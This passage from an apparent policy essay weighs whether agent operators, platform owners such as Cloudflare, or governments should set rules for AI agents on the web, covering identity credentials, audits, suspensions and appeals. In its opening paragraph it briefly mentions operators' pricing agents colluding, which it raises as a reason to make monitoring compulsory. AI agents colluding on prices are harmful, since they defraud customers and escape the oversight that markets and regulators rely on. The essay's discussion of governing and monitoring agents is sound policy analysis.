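Operators have a good claim to write the rules, because they know what their agents do and must work within the limits. Garrido-Merchán presents self-government by users, based on Ostrom's principles, as a third option besides markets and state regulation, though mainly for shared data, computing power and models. But operators can profit at other people's expense, for example when their pricing agents collude, so Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's rules to make monitoring compulsory. Garrido-Merchán also acknowledges the risk of free riding. The open internet also has no list of operators who could vote.

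Platform owners can act faster, and they bear much of the burden when agents misbehave. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare made this case in November 2026. The company wants websites to be able to hold both an agent's operator and its user accountable. It already lets its customers act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

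However, platform owners have interests of their own. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices without seeing advertisements threatens some business models. Cloudflare lets its customers choose to block some agents only on pages with advertising, which protects the customers' income more than their servers. Large agent companies could also favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, such as the $20,000 audit.

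Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take its proposals to standards bodies, but Rijo reports that the coalition's members are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether small operators have a say. This uncertainty is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that the coalition has excluded anyone, and Cloudflare says it wants open standards.

Suspensions will not last without some barrier to entry, but requirements that grow with an agent's traffic or spending would be fairer than one fixed fee. A rejected operator should also be able to appeal to someone who does not compete with it.

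States can require all of this by law, and they can protect people who belong to no platform or coalition. Reid and colleagues identify several gaps that voluntary groups cannot close, since nobody has the standing to issue and cancel identities for every agent on the internet. But agents easily cross borders, beyond which national laws are hard to apply. Governments also aren't necessarily ahead of industry. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying agents.

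Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to bring the parties together on identity, but none had taken this on by August 2026. Such a body could offer low-cost credentials to any operator and leave booking limits to the suppliers and customers who understand them. A small operator could then use one credential on many platforms, and a platform could no longer justify excluding it by saying it didn't know who the operator was.
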